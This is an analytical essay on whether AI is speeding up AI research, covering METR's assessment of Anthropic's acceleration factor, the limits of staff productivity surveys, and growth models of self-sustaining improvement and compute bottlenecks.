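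Naam's claim about the trend holds only at high reliability. OpenAI's 80 percent horizon barely moved between March and October, but agents' unaided success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled. That gain hardly affects the 80 percent figure, but it matters to a researcher who delegates many such tasks. Naam is therefore right that the charts don't show how long a task one can safely hand over, but we can't conclude from the same data that progress on real work has stalled.

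How much reliability people need depends on how expensive failures are. Marcus objects that a horizon at 50 percent success doesn't address reliability at all. Redwood Research estimates, however, that leading models complete tasks at their 50 percent horizon for about 3 percent of what a person would cost. If a person has to redo every failed task from scratch, the expected cost is 3 percent for the agent plus half the human cost, or 53 percent in total. Delegating then saves money as long as checking the results costs less than the remaining 47 percent. A maintainer can often check a small bug fix well within that limit, but research papers take longer to check. Kirgis and colleagues report that a thorough review takes an expert days.

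## Is AI progress speeding up, and is AI the cause?

If AI speeds up research, a company's models should eventually improve faster. Anthropic's models probably have been improving faster since late 2025, and AI probably explains a good part of the change. The best evidence is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR thinks the pace has roughly doubled, but the data it was free to publish would also fit a much smaller increase.

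### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Together they did the work of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and received benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute (the computing power used for training), and records of how efficient the company's training methods had become. The blogger thezvi quotes METR's longer list, which includes headcount and data attributing progress to particular staff members. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

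*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so all the scores for those models come from Anthropic. METR controlled the methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published text.

Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, mostly for data analysis, but didn't pay it. One member of METR's team had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

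METR had not expected a large acceleration. Improvements get harder to find, and progress depends heavily on growing computing power, so a clear speed-up would probably require a remarkable increase in some other input. METR's conclusion went against this expectation, which is a modest point in its favour. The published estimate is the view of most, but not all, of the staff on the project.

### Two slopes and their ratio

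METR measured the pace with the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. On a chart of scores against dates, one line describes the models up to October 2025 and another the models since then. The acceleration factor is

*A* = *r*<sub>after</sub> / *r*<sub>before</sub>

where each *r* is the slope of a line in index points per year. The date for an unreleased model is the day most Anthropic employees could use it.

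In METR's main analysis, *A* is 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The later line on METR's chart rises by 29 points a year, as dprkay (2026) notes in *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Dividing 29 by 1.9 gives an earlier slope of about 15 points a year. At that pace, the past year's 29 points would have taken nearly two years. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's own comparison, that the past year brought as much benchmark progress as October 2023 to October 2025.

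METR's overall judgment is separate from this calculation and draws on evidence it couldn't publish. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

Because *A* is a ratio, an error in the old slope matters as much as one in the new. If Anthropic's models really gained 20 points a year before October 2025 instead of 15, the same recent progress would give a factor of 1.45. METR itself lists reasons to suspect that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow.

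### A lasting change or a single jump

One exceptional model can also make a line look steeper. Suppose the pace stays at 15 points a year, but one release adds a one-off seven points. That year's gain is 22 points, which looks like a 1.5-fold acceleration, although the next year's gain will be 15 again.

Claude Mythos Preview might have been such a release. It belongs to a larger class of model than Opus, previously Anthropic's largest. As thezvi concedes, someone who looks only at public models can argue that progress jumped with Mythos and otherwise continued at its old pace.

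The unreleased models make it harder to argue that Mythos was only a one-time jump. The Indian Express lists three recent ones, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. After a one-time jump, time horizons should have grown at the old rate from a higher starting point. They grew faster, and METR considered a lasting change more plausible once it had included the unreleased models. However, these models are at the end of the trend line, where each point has the most influence on the slope. An error in Model 4's score would change the slope more than the same error for a model from early 2026.

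A jump and a steeper slope could also have happened together. In dprkay's version of the chart, a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier pace fits the data quite well. This was a quick exercise that dprkay had Claude do with published points, but it shows that the lasting part of the speed-up could be smaller than 1.9 times.

Anthropic's published estimates also rose. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi, and the card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. Infobae reports that METR says its own figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The figures 1.5, 1.7 and 1.9 do not establish that the speed-up is itself growing, because the first is a lower limit, all three lie within METR's confidence interval, and each new model changes the fitted line for the whole period since October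 2025.

### How the method changes the answer

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of computing the index give values from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa attributes this range to different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and reports that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

An assumption about difficulty can matter this much because Anthropic's benchmarks are close to saturation. In the logistic formula behind Epoch AI's index, if a model passes a share *p* of a benchmark, its ability relative to the benchmark's difficulty is proportional to

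ln( *p* / (1 − *p*) )

Raising a benchmark score from 50 to 67 percent increases its log-odds by about 0.7, and so does raising it from 95 to 97.5 percent. Near the top of a test, an improvement of two or three percentage points therefore counts as a large gain in ability, and a few faulty questions could hide or create such a gain. The same improvement represents more progress if the benchmark has many very hard questions than if it has few, and the scores alone may not reveal which is true. The newest models have the highest scores, so treating equal increases in log-odds as equal gains in ability mostly affects the estimated rate of recent progress.

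The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations. One is that the figures for Anthropic's earlier period may be too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the change. The other is that other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make Anthropic's scores the better guide to real ability. The published scores don't show which explanation is right.

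| Estimate | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, system card for Opus 5.5 | at least 1.5 |
| Anthropic, system card for Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR, main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (1.5–2.8) |
| METR, other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1–2.9 |
| METR, models from all developers | 1.4 |
| dprkay, slope after a jump at Mythos | 1.63 |
| METR, overall judgment | about 2 (1.3 or 3 unsurprising) |

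Every row is above 1, so some acceleration is likely. But the seven measurements mostly reuse the same scores, so a fault in the benchmarks would affect nearly all of them.

Even a perfect index would cover only tasks with checkable answers. Naam objects that such tests favour clear-cut tasks over messy real work, and METR agrees that the AECI's focus on verifiable tasks could make it overestimate the acceleration. METR also mentions evidence that the AECI could underestimate it, since the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

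### Why Epoch AI's index looks steadier

Epoch AI's public index shows no doubling in the pace of progress after October 2025. Epoch first found that the best score had been rising by about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly twice as fast as before. Its later estimate, with data up to September 2026, was 14 points a year since September 2024. The best score rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. The index therefore shows one clear acceleration, in 2024, around the start of METR's reference period.

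Unreleased models may explain part of the difference. Epoch AI can score a model only once outsiders can test it, while METR's chart includes models that only Anthropic's staff have used. If companies always released their models three months after staff began using them, Epoch's index would show a change of pace three months late. If they began holding their best models back for longer, the index could keep rising at its old rate while progress inside the companies sped up.

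This can explain only so much. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates on METR's chart as public models and differ from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, which dprkay calculates is about three weeks of progress at the new pace. The Haiku 5.5 card also put the speed-up at 1.7 before METR added its newest models.

Another part of the explanation may be that the two indices track different sets of models. Epoch AI's trend follows the best model from any company. A company that starts behind the leader and catches up can double its own rate of improvement without the record rising any faster. METR's lower estimate for all developers would fit this. However, if points on the two indices are roughly comparable, Anthropic's old pace of 15 points a year was no slower than the frontier's, which would count against the suspicion that an unusually slow start inflated the factor. How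 well the points match is uncertain because Anthropic selects its own benchmarks for its index.

Time horizons can't settle the matter, since METR's latest doubling time is an average over several years.

If Anthropic's acceleration is real and lasting, the public index should rise faster as models like Model 4 reach customers, unless companies delay releasing them or Anthropic remains behind a rival whose pace hasn't changed.

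### What changed in late 2025

Each tenfold increase in training compute tends to add a similar number of index points, so if compute grows by the same percentage every year, it adds points at the same rate before and after October 2025. Compute could have caused the acceleration only if it had started growing faster. METR saw Anthropic's figures and is confident that faster compute growth wasn't the cause.

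Even with training compute ruled out, several possible causes besides AI remain. Anthropic could have found better data or a better training method, or given its researchers more computing power for experiments, which is separate from the computing power used to train the final models. Brinsa reports that one researcher told METR hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Anthropic could also have moved computing power from safety research to work on capabilities. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between the two, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through the project, before METR had reached any conclusion.

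METR believes that causes other than AI probably played a large role in the speedup of late 2025. The timing supports this. Anthropic's own ratings had AI leading less than 1 percent of the company's research and development in February 2026, four months after the speedup began, so if AI contributed at the start, it did so as an assistant.

METR considers AI the main cause by October 2026 and attributes perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to it. If the pace has doubled, that means that without AI, Anthropic would still be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. The 80 percent figure is a subjective guess, and METR calls the uncertainty substantial. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up AI had caused.

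The interviews suggest how AI could speed up AI progress. In an interview that Brinsa describes, a researcher said that coding a single idea used to take one or two days, so some experiments were never run. Now that AI writes the code, the researchers try far more ideas. According to METR, AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people and can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life".

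This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't establish the size of the effect. Researchers presumably skipped the experiments they thought least promising, so ten times as many experiments should yield less than ten times as much progress. According to Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), METR had further reasons for its attribution, which Anthropic redacted. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted version.

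### What a twelvefold gain in productivity would mean

In October, staff reported an average productivity gain of around 12 times, about double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The figure came from informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system, in which people voted with emoji. An average can also hide large differences between people. If eight out of ten voters chose 5 and two chose 40, the average would be 12, even though most chose less than half that.

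Earlier surveys had similar problems. In *wunan's shortform*, a forum user relays figures from an earlier system card in which heavy users of AI reported a median gain of two times and a mean of over three. The mean is higher because some people gave much larger answers. The user does not believe the figures because METR's 2025 trial found that programmers overestimate how much AI helps them.

In May 2026, METR judged that a staff survey Anthropic had used in its February risk report provided little evidence about the overall risk (METR, 2026). It said that the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse and poorly framed, and people rarely give well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

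Cotra nevertheless thinks that a gain of roughly tenfold is about what a doubled pace would require. Her argument starts from effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better methods. Since training compute hasn't grown faster, better methods must account for the whole acceleration. If they provided a share *s* of the old pace, and the overall pace has risen by a factor *A*, the rate at which methods improve must have risen by

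*F* = 1 + (*A* − 1)/*s*

When the pace of progress doubles, *F* is 3 if methods provided half of the earlier progress and 2.5 if they provided two-thirds. Cotra estimates that *F* is 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so the rate of discovery grows with the square root of each. If the computing power for experiments follows its old trend, the gain in labour has to be *F* squared, or between four and nine times. She raises this to about ten times because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

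Cotra is surprised by how closely this matches the staff's estimate of 12. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because a small change in *A* changes the required gain a lot. The table assumes that methods provided half of the earlier progress and that AI caused all of the acceleration. It also leaves out Cotra's last step.

| Overall acceleration | Speed-up in finding better methods | Required gain in labour |
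|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 5 | 25 |

METR wouldn't be surprised if the acceleration were as low as a factor of 1.3 or as high as 3, and the gain required to explain it varies almost tenfold across that range. Quite different survey results would therefore also have seemed to fit.

However, the same model also makes the polls more informative, because the square root reduces the effect of errors in them. A true labour gain of 12 times would give an overall acceleration of 2.2. If staff had overestimated their gain threefold and the true figure were four, the acceleration would still be 1.5, and if they were only twice as productive, it would be 1.2. Even badly inflated answers are therefore compatible with a real speed-up. But these numbers all assume that labour and computing for experiments are equally important, and nobody has measured that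 inside Anthropic in a form that outsiders can check.

The timing also makes a direct comparison difficult. The staff estimate of 12, given in October, was about the most capable internal model. The models behind the 1.9 figure had finished training by then, so their developers had mostly worked with weaker assistants.

The model can also be used to test the view of the researcher who put hiring first. In the model, if Anthropic had twice as many researchers as its old trend predicted, they would find better methods about 1.4 times as fast, and the overall pace would rise by a factor of 1.2. That is about as much as METR leaves for all causes other than AI. For hiring alone to double the pace, Anthropic would need nine times as many researchers as the trend predicted. Cotra assumes that its human workforce has kept growing at roughly the old rate. METR had the headcount data to test this,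 but the public doesn't. An exceptional hire could also contribute far more than an average one.

### What outsiders have to take on trust

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, but the public version lacks most of the key evidence. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic redacted key intermediate measures, estimates of how fast its methods are improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The estimates of improvement in methods are the most relevant to what caused the acceleration, because they would show whether research had sped up or only the scores were rising faster.

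Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its safety policy on scaling, defended the redactions. In a statement published in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. The argument makes sense for a description of new training methods but is less convincing for a single ratio or a headcount, from which a competitor would learn much less.

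McCandlish also wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own and that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up research. This agreement adds little independent support, because he and METR relied on the same internal data. METR also has mixed incentives because, as it noted, it could lose future access to companies if it criticizes redactions.

An episode from August shows how much unpublished wording can matter. In its public risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up research significantly but had not doubled its pace. The private version was less definite, Brinsa reports. It gave a central estimate for the speed-up factor of just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, but added that the true factor could plausibly exceed two. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration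 of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

Given uncertainties this large, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless. It drew attention because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. McCandlish promised that, within weeks of METR's report, Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the pace, including where the company stands against that policy.

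## Can the speed-up feed on itself?

Anthropic's models have probably been improving faster since late 2025, but that doesn't show whether the acceleration would continue if the company stopped hiring and adding chips. A better tool can speed up research once and leave it at a new, steady pace. But if faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research again, the pace can keep rising with the same staff and computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls this self-sustaining acceleration, and reserves "intelligence explosion" for growth that reaches infinity in finite time. It estimates that AI's contribution to its own development was still too weak for self-sustaining acceleration in 2026, but the shortfall is small enough that other plausible assumptions would reverse that conclusion.

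### When AI does part of the work

By Amdahl's law, if AI does a fraction *f* of the research *s* times faster and people do the rest at their old speed, the research as a whole goes 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*) times faster.

| Share of the work that AI does | Overall speed-up if AI is 10 times faster | Limit if AI takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

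The work left to people sets the limit, so at high levels of automation small changes in their share matter a great deal.

Each row of the table shows a one-off gain. A company that automates half of its research reaches 1.8 times its old pace and stays there until AI gets faster or takes over more of the work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models both improvements as results of better technology, which gets more AI research out of each chip and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do.

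The shrinking of people's share of the work matters more in the long run. Suppose AI's part takes almost no time and people's part has fallen to 10 percent, so research goes ten times faster than before. If the next doubling in the quality of AI software cuts people's part to 5 percent, research speed doubles to 20 times the original, and a loop is possible. If people's part then stays at 5 percent, research never gets faster than that, however good AI becomes at everything else.

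Amdahl's law assumes that the mix of work stays the same, but people do more of a task when it takes less time. Suppose programming takes half of researchers' time and every result needs a fixed amount of code. Even instant programming could then only double the number of results, and therefore the amount of code. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code, so their mix of work must have changed.

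Thomas Kwa's note for METR (2026) gives two explanations for the eightfold increase. If extra code is a poor substitute for other research work, AI must have made coding at least 23 times faster, and researchers have moved their time to other bottlenecks. If extra code is very useful, a much smaller gain in coding speed would produce the same increase. The 23-fold figure follows from the model's assumptions and isn't a measurement. Amdahl's law may set too low a limit on the overall speed-up when researchers can redesign their work around code that takes little effort to produce.

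### When AI supplies all the research effort

A standard model from the economics of growth shows what could happen once AI does all of the research:

*S*′/*S* = *k* × *I*<sup>λ</sup> × *S*<sup>−β</sup>

*S* is the efficiency of AI software. If *S* doubles, developers need half as much computing power to train a model of a given ability. *S*′/*S* is the rate at which software improves, *I* is research effort and *k* is a constant.

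The exponent λ describes how much additional research effort speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. λ is usually below 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work and some steps have to wait for others. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, cited in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), Phil Trammell warns that such limits on parallel work could delay a technological singularity even after AI has automated research.

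The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If research effort stays constant, each doubling of *S* divides the rate of improvement by 2<sup>β</sup>.

The returns to research are *r* = λ/β. When software and effort both grow steadily, the left side of the equation is constant, so the two changes on the right must cancel. They cancel when software grows *r* times as fast as effort, so each doubling of effort brings *r* doublings of software.

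Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers of the same ability. Effort is then proportional to software, or *I* = *cS*, and the equation becomes

*S*′/*S* = *k* × *c*<sup>λ</sup> × *S*<sup>λ−β</sup>

If *r* is greater than 1, then λ is greater than β and the rate of improvement rises as software gets better. If *r* is less than 1, the exponent is negative and the rate falls. If *r* is exactly 1, software keeps growing exponentially at a constant rate.

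Each doubling takes 2<sup>β−λ</sup> times as long as the one before. The table assumes that λ is 0.6 and that the first doubling takes six months. The values of β are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.

| Doubling | *r* = 1.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 5.2 months | 6 months | 6.9 months |
| Fifth | 3.4 months | 6 months | 10.4 months |
| Tenth | 1.7 months | 6 months | 20.9 months |
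| All ten | 35 months | 60 months | 121 months |

With *r* at 1.5, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 46 months. Software can't become infinitely efficient, so some assumption of the model has to fail before then. With *r* at 0.75, software still becomes a thousand times more efficient, but this takes ten years instead of three. After two doublings, the two cases are less than two months apart, so it would be hard to tell early on which one applied.

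### How high are the returns to research?

Researchers can estimate *r* by dividing the past growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both tripled every year, which puts *r* at 1, the border between acceleration and slowdown.

Neither growth rate is well known. Estimates of how fast software improves differ widely, partly because some cover only pretraining and others cover all the methods that go into a model. The table uses the estimates Cunningham and colleagues collected and their assumption that effort triples each year.

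| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in software efficiency | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Pretraining of frontier models | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, an earlier estimate | 3 times | 1.0 |
| All methods, a 2025 estimate | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| All methods, a 2026 estimate | 10 times | 2.1 |

A longer record gives a value near the middle. Between 2019 and 2026, the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700, or about 2.5 per year.

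The figures for effort are rough as well. The number of staff at leading companies has grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips 3.3-fold. Outsiders don't know how companies divide their research budgets between people, experiments and running AI agents. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. So effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year, and a value of *r* from older data may no longer apply.

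There is little historical evidence that progress feeds on itself when humans do all the research. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research. Studies of software have found the same, including a 2025 report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation. But these findings only show that β is positive. If AIs did the research, better software would also increase the number of researchers, so *r* could still exceed 1. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) cites a 2024 study that found this possible, though the evidence was mixed and imperfect.

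The estimates also come from years in which developers kept training larger models. Hans Gundlach and his co-authors found better methods have helped large models more than small ones, which is why the table has two values for them. If some methods help only at larger scales, a company with a fixed stock of chips would gain less from new ideas than the past record suggests. But developers may have found methods that suit large models because they were building large models. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company short of chips would look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do.

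### Can more AI labour replace computing power?

Software improvements can multiply the number of AI researchers, but they don't add the chips those researchers need to test their ideas. This is the main objection to a loop that runs on software alone. Its strength depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If the elasticity is above 1, more labour can largely make up for a lack of computing power, but if it is below 1, the scarcer input increasingly limits progress.

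The table shows how much faster research would go if AI labour multiplied while computing power for experiments stayed the same, assuming the two inputs start out equally important.

| AI labour | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, research can at most double in speed without more chips. The formula is the same as Amdahl's law for a job that is half automated, except that computing power limits the speed-up instead of the people doing the other half.

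According to Whitfill and Wu, once AI has fully replaced human researchers, an *r* greater than 1 is enough for an explosion if the elasticity is above 1. If the elasticity is below 1, the shortage of computing caps research effort, so growth can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case, human researchers alone could also have produced an explosion, which they find implausible.

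At an elasticity of 1, research effort is labour raised to one power times computing raised to another, with the two powers adding up to 1. The condition is then that *r* times the power on labour exceeds 1. If that power is 0.5, as in Cotra's calculation about Anthropic, *r* has to be above 2. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies a similar model to technology in general and uses 0.7 for the mental part of the work, based on labour's share of research spending, which would lower the threshold to about 1.4. The central estimate of *r*, 1, is below both thresholds, and the highest, 2.1, is above both.

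To measure the elasticity, Whitfill and Wu compiled data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period. The more companies responded by increasing computing per employee, the higher the elasticity. Whitfill and Wu estimated it at 2.6 from 27 yearly observations, which suggests that labour can replace computing quite easily.

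Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of raw computing power. Researchers often need to test an idea on a model close in size to the best ones. As models grew, the price of such a test rose faster than wages, even though computing got cheaper. With this measure, the same 27 observations gave an elasticity of −0.1. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

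Neither result is reliable enough to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on computing for research, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much for research as for training. The assumption comes from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. It implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, but that number is one of the two inputs whose relationship they wanted to measure. Epoch AI later estimated that 90 percent of OpenAI's computing for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs, which is nine times as much for research as for training.

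Better judgment can also save computing power. If a test on a model a thousandth of the full size is informative enough, a researcher can run a thousand such tests with the computing power needed for one at full size. A fixed saving wouldn't change the condition for an explosion, but a saving that grew as AI improved would make computing power less of a bottleneck. Jaffe and Sherburn's experiments suggest that something like this is happening on problems with a clear score, since the best model typically needed less than half as much computing power as the best human expert. But those problems were small, and the result may not carry over to choosing experiments for a frontier model.

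In practice, companies can also buy more chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong incentive to give them more computing power. He uses a rule from Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour<sup>0.55</sup> × computing<sup>0.45</sup>. To triple progress through labour alone, Anthropic would need 7.4 times as much labour. If research computing grows by the same factor as labour, tripling both is enough.

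Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration, compared with METR's estimate of 80 percent. The argument is based on what Anthropic had reason to do, so how far it applies depends on how much computing power the company actually added. If Tadepalli is right, part of the speed-up came from spending and would end if money or chips ran short.

Spending can also form a loop. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for chips, which help produce better models. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop adds to the software loop, so the two together can sustain an acceleration even when neither could alone. The economic loop is slower, because companies have to raise capital and find electricity. It also faces political resistance. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

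### How strong is the loop now?

A loop doesn't require full automation. Suppose research effort rises by *e* percent whenever software improves by one percent. Putting *I* = *cS*<sup>*e*</sup> into the growth equation shows that the acceleration sustains itself if

*r* × *e* > 1

With full automation and no shortage of computing power, *e* is 1, so the earlier condition applies and *r* must exceed 1. While people still do part of the work, *e* is normally lower.

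To estimate *e*, Cunningham and colleagues use Epoch AI's capability index. Doubling the computing power used for training has added about 4.5 points to a model's score, and they assume that doubling software efficiency does the same. If *r* is 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points also double research effort, which is an increase of about 15 percent per index point.

They then estimate how much AI has helped so far. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its programming agent in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For the productivity gain over this period, they use the roughly fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported with Claude Mythos Preview, which works out to about 9 percent per point. At 15 percent per point, productivity would have risen more than ninefold.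 They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough", though they appear to be strengthening.

Two of the inputs Cunningham and colleagues use are especially doubtful. The highest estimate of *r* is more than double their value, and they themselves consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, the claim would mean AI is as useful as having every technical employee do everything four times faster, including meetings and thinking. The post calls this very unlikely.

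Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Greenblatt estimates the true gain in labour productivity at around 1.6 times. Todd calculates that this would speed up overall AI progress only about 1.2 times, because progress also depends on computing power.

The table below shows the loop's strength under different assumptions, calculated with Cunningham and colleagues' method. Two of the rows allow for a fixed supply of computing by assuming that effort rises with labour to the power 0.55, as in Greenblatt's rule.

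| Assumptions | Strength of the loop, *r* × *e* |
|---|---|
| Fourfold gain, *r* = 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Fourfold gain, *r* = 1 (Cunningham and colleagues) | 0.6 |
| Fourfold gain, *r* = 1, computing fixed | 0.3 |
| 1.6-fold gain, *r* = 1 | 0.2 |
| 1.6-fold gain, *r* = 1, computing fixed | 0.1 |

Only the first row has a strength above 1, and it combines the highest estimate of *r* with a productivity figure that few outsiders believe. Naam estimates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If that estimate applies to this same loop, the strength is 0.1 to 0.2, which is what Greenblatt's lower productivity figure gives.

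The strength of the loop can change as models improve. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. But Anthropic's later polls don't clearly show the loop strengthening further. The gain that staff reported rose from about four times with Mythos Preview to 12 times in October 2026. Anthropic's models improved by perhaps 15 to 20 points on the company's own index over that period, assuming the recent pace of 29 points a year, so the reported gain grew by 5 to 7 percent per point. This comparison is very rough because the surveys used different methods and Anthropic's index isn't the same as Epoch AI's.

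### Does METR's finding of no clear bottleneck conflict with this?

In its assessment of Anthropic, METR looked for anything that would stop progress over the next 12 months. According to the report, as quoted by the blogger thezvi, METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, data, or computing for training and experiments, and concluded that there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration. But METR wasn't confident in its view of the bottlenecks. It said this view had changed several times as it received more detailed information, and that it might be missing important bottlenecks. The blogger's summary, "There are no clear bottlenecks in the way", omits these doubts.

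Anthropic's redactions include the analysis behind the finding, and METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

METR's finding and the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues are compatible because they answer different questions. Cunningham and colleagues asked whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing, while METR asked whether anything was likely to stop progress within a year at a company whose resources are still growing. The calculation is also older. Cunningham works at METR, which published a note on the paper on 22 July 2026, three weeks before METR staff began work at Anthropic.

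The growth model shows how both can be right. Suppose staff and computing make research effort grow at a rate *x*. Software that improves at a rate *g* adds *e* × *g* to the growth of effort. In steady growth, *g* is *r* times the total growth of effort, so

*g* = *r* × (*x* + *e* × *g*), which gives *g* = *r* × *x* / (1 − *r* × *e*)

Without any help from AI, software would improve at the rate *r* × *x*. The feedback multiplies that rate by 1 / (1 − *r* × *e*). When the feedback strength, *r* × *e*, is 0.6, software eventually improves 2.5 times as fast, but the loop isn't self-sustaining, because the improvement would gradually slow down if staff and computing stopped growing.

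A factor of 2.5 falls within Cotra's estimate that Anthropic now finds better methods two to three times as fast as before. The two agree only loosely, because the formula describes a steady state that would take time to reach. A doubling in Anthropic's pace doesn't by itself imply that the loop can now sustain itself.

Naam's estimate is harder to reconcile with METR's. At a strength of 0.1 to 0.2, feedback would make software improve only 11 to 25 percent faster, far too little to explain most of a doubling in the overall pace. The two estimates therefore differ on how much AI already contributes, and new evidence about bottlenecks wouldn't resolve that difference.

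The formula also implies little sudden change when the loop becomes self-sustaining, because the multiplier is already 5 at a strength of 0.8 and 10 at 0.9. A company just below the threshold could keep accelerating its progress for years as long as it kept adding researchers and chips.

METR's finding covers only 12 months, and a feedback loop can be strong at first and then weaken. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts, because AI helps more with some parts of training than with others. Suppose two necessary processes use equal amounts of computing and AI improves only one of them. Even if that process needed no computing at all, overall efficiency would only double. Some improvements also have a natural limit. If code for graphics chips runs at 50 percent of the hardware's capacity, it can become at most twice as fast.

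AI probably helps most with gains of this kind at present, because a program can quickly check whether code runs faster. Agents stalled early in METR's speedrun experiment, which Cunningham and colleagues take as a sign that spending more on running agents soon stops helping. The newer models that Jaffe and Sherburn tested did better against experts, so agents may now stall later.

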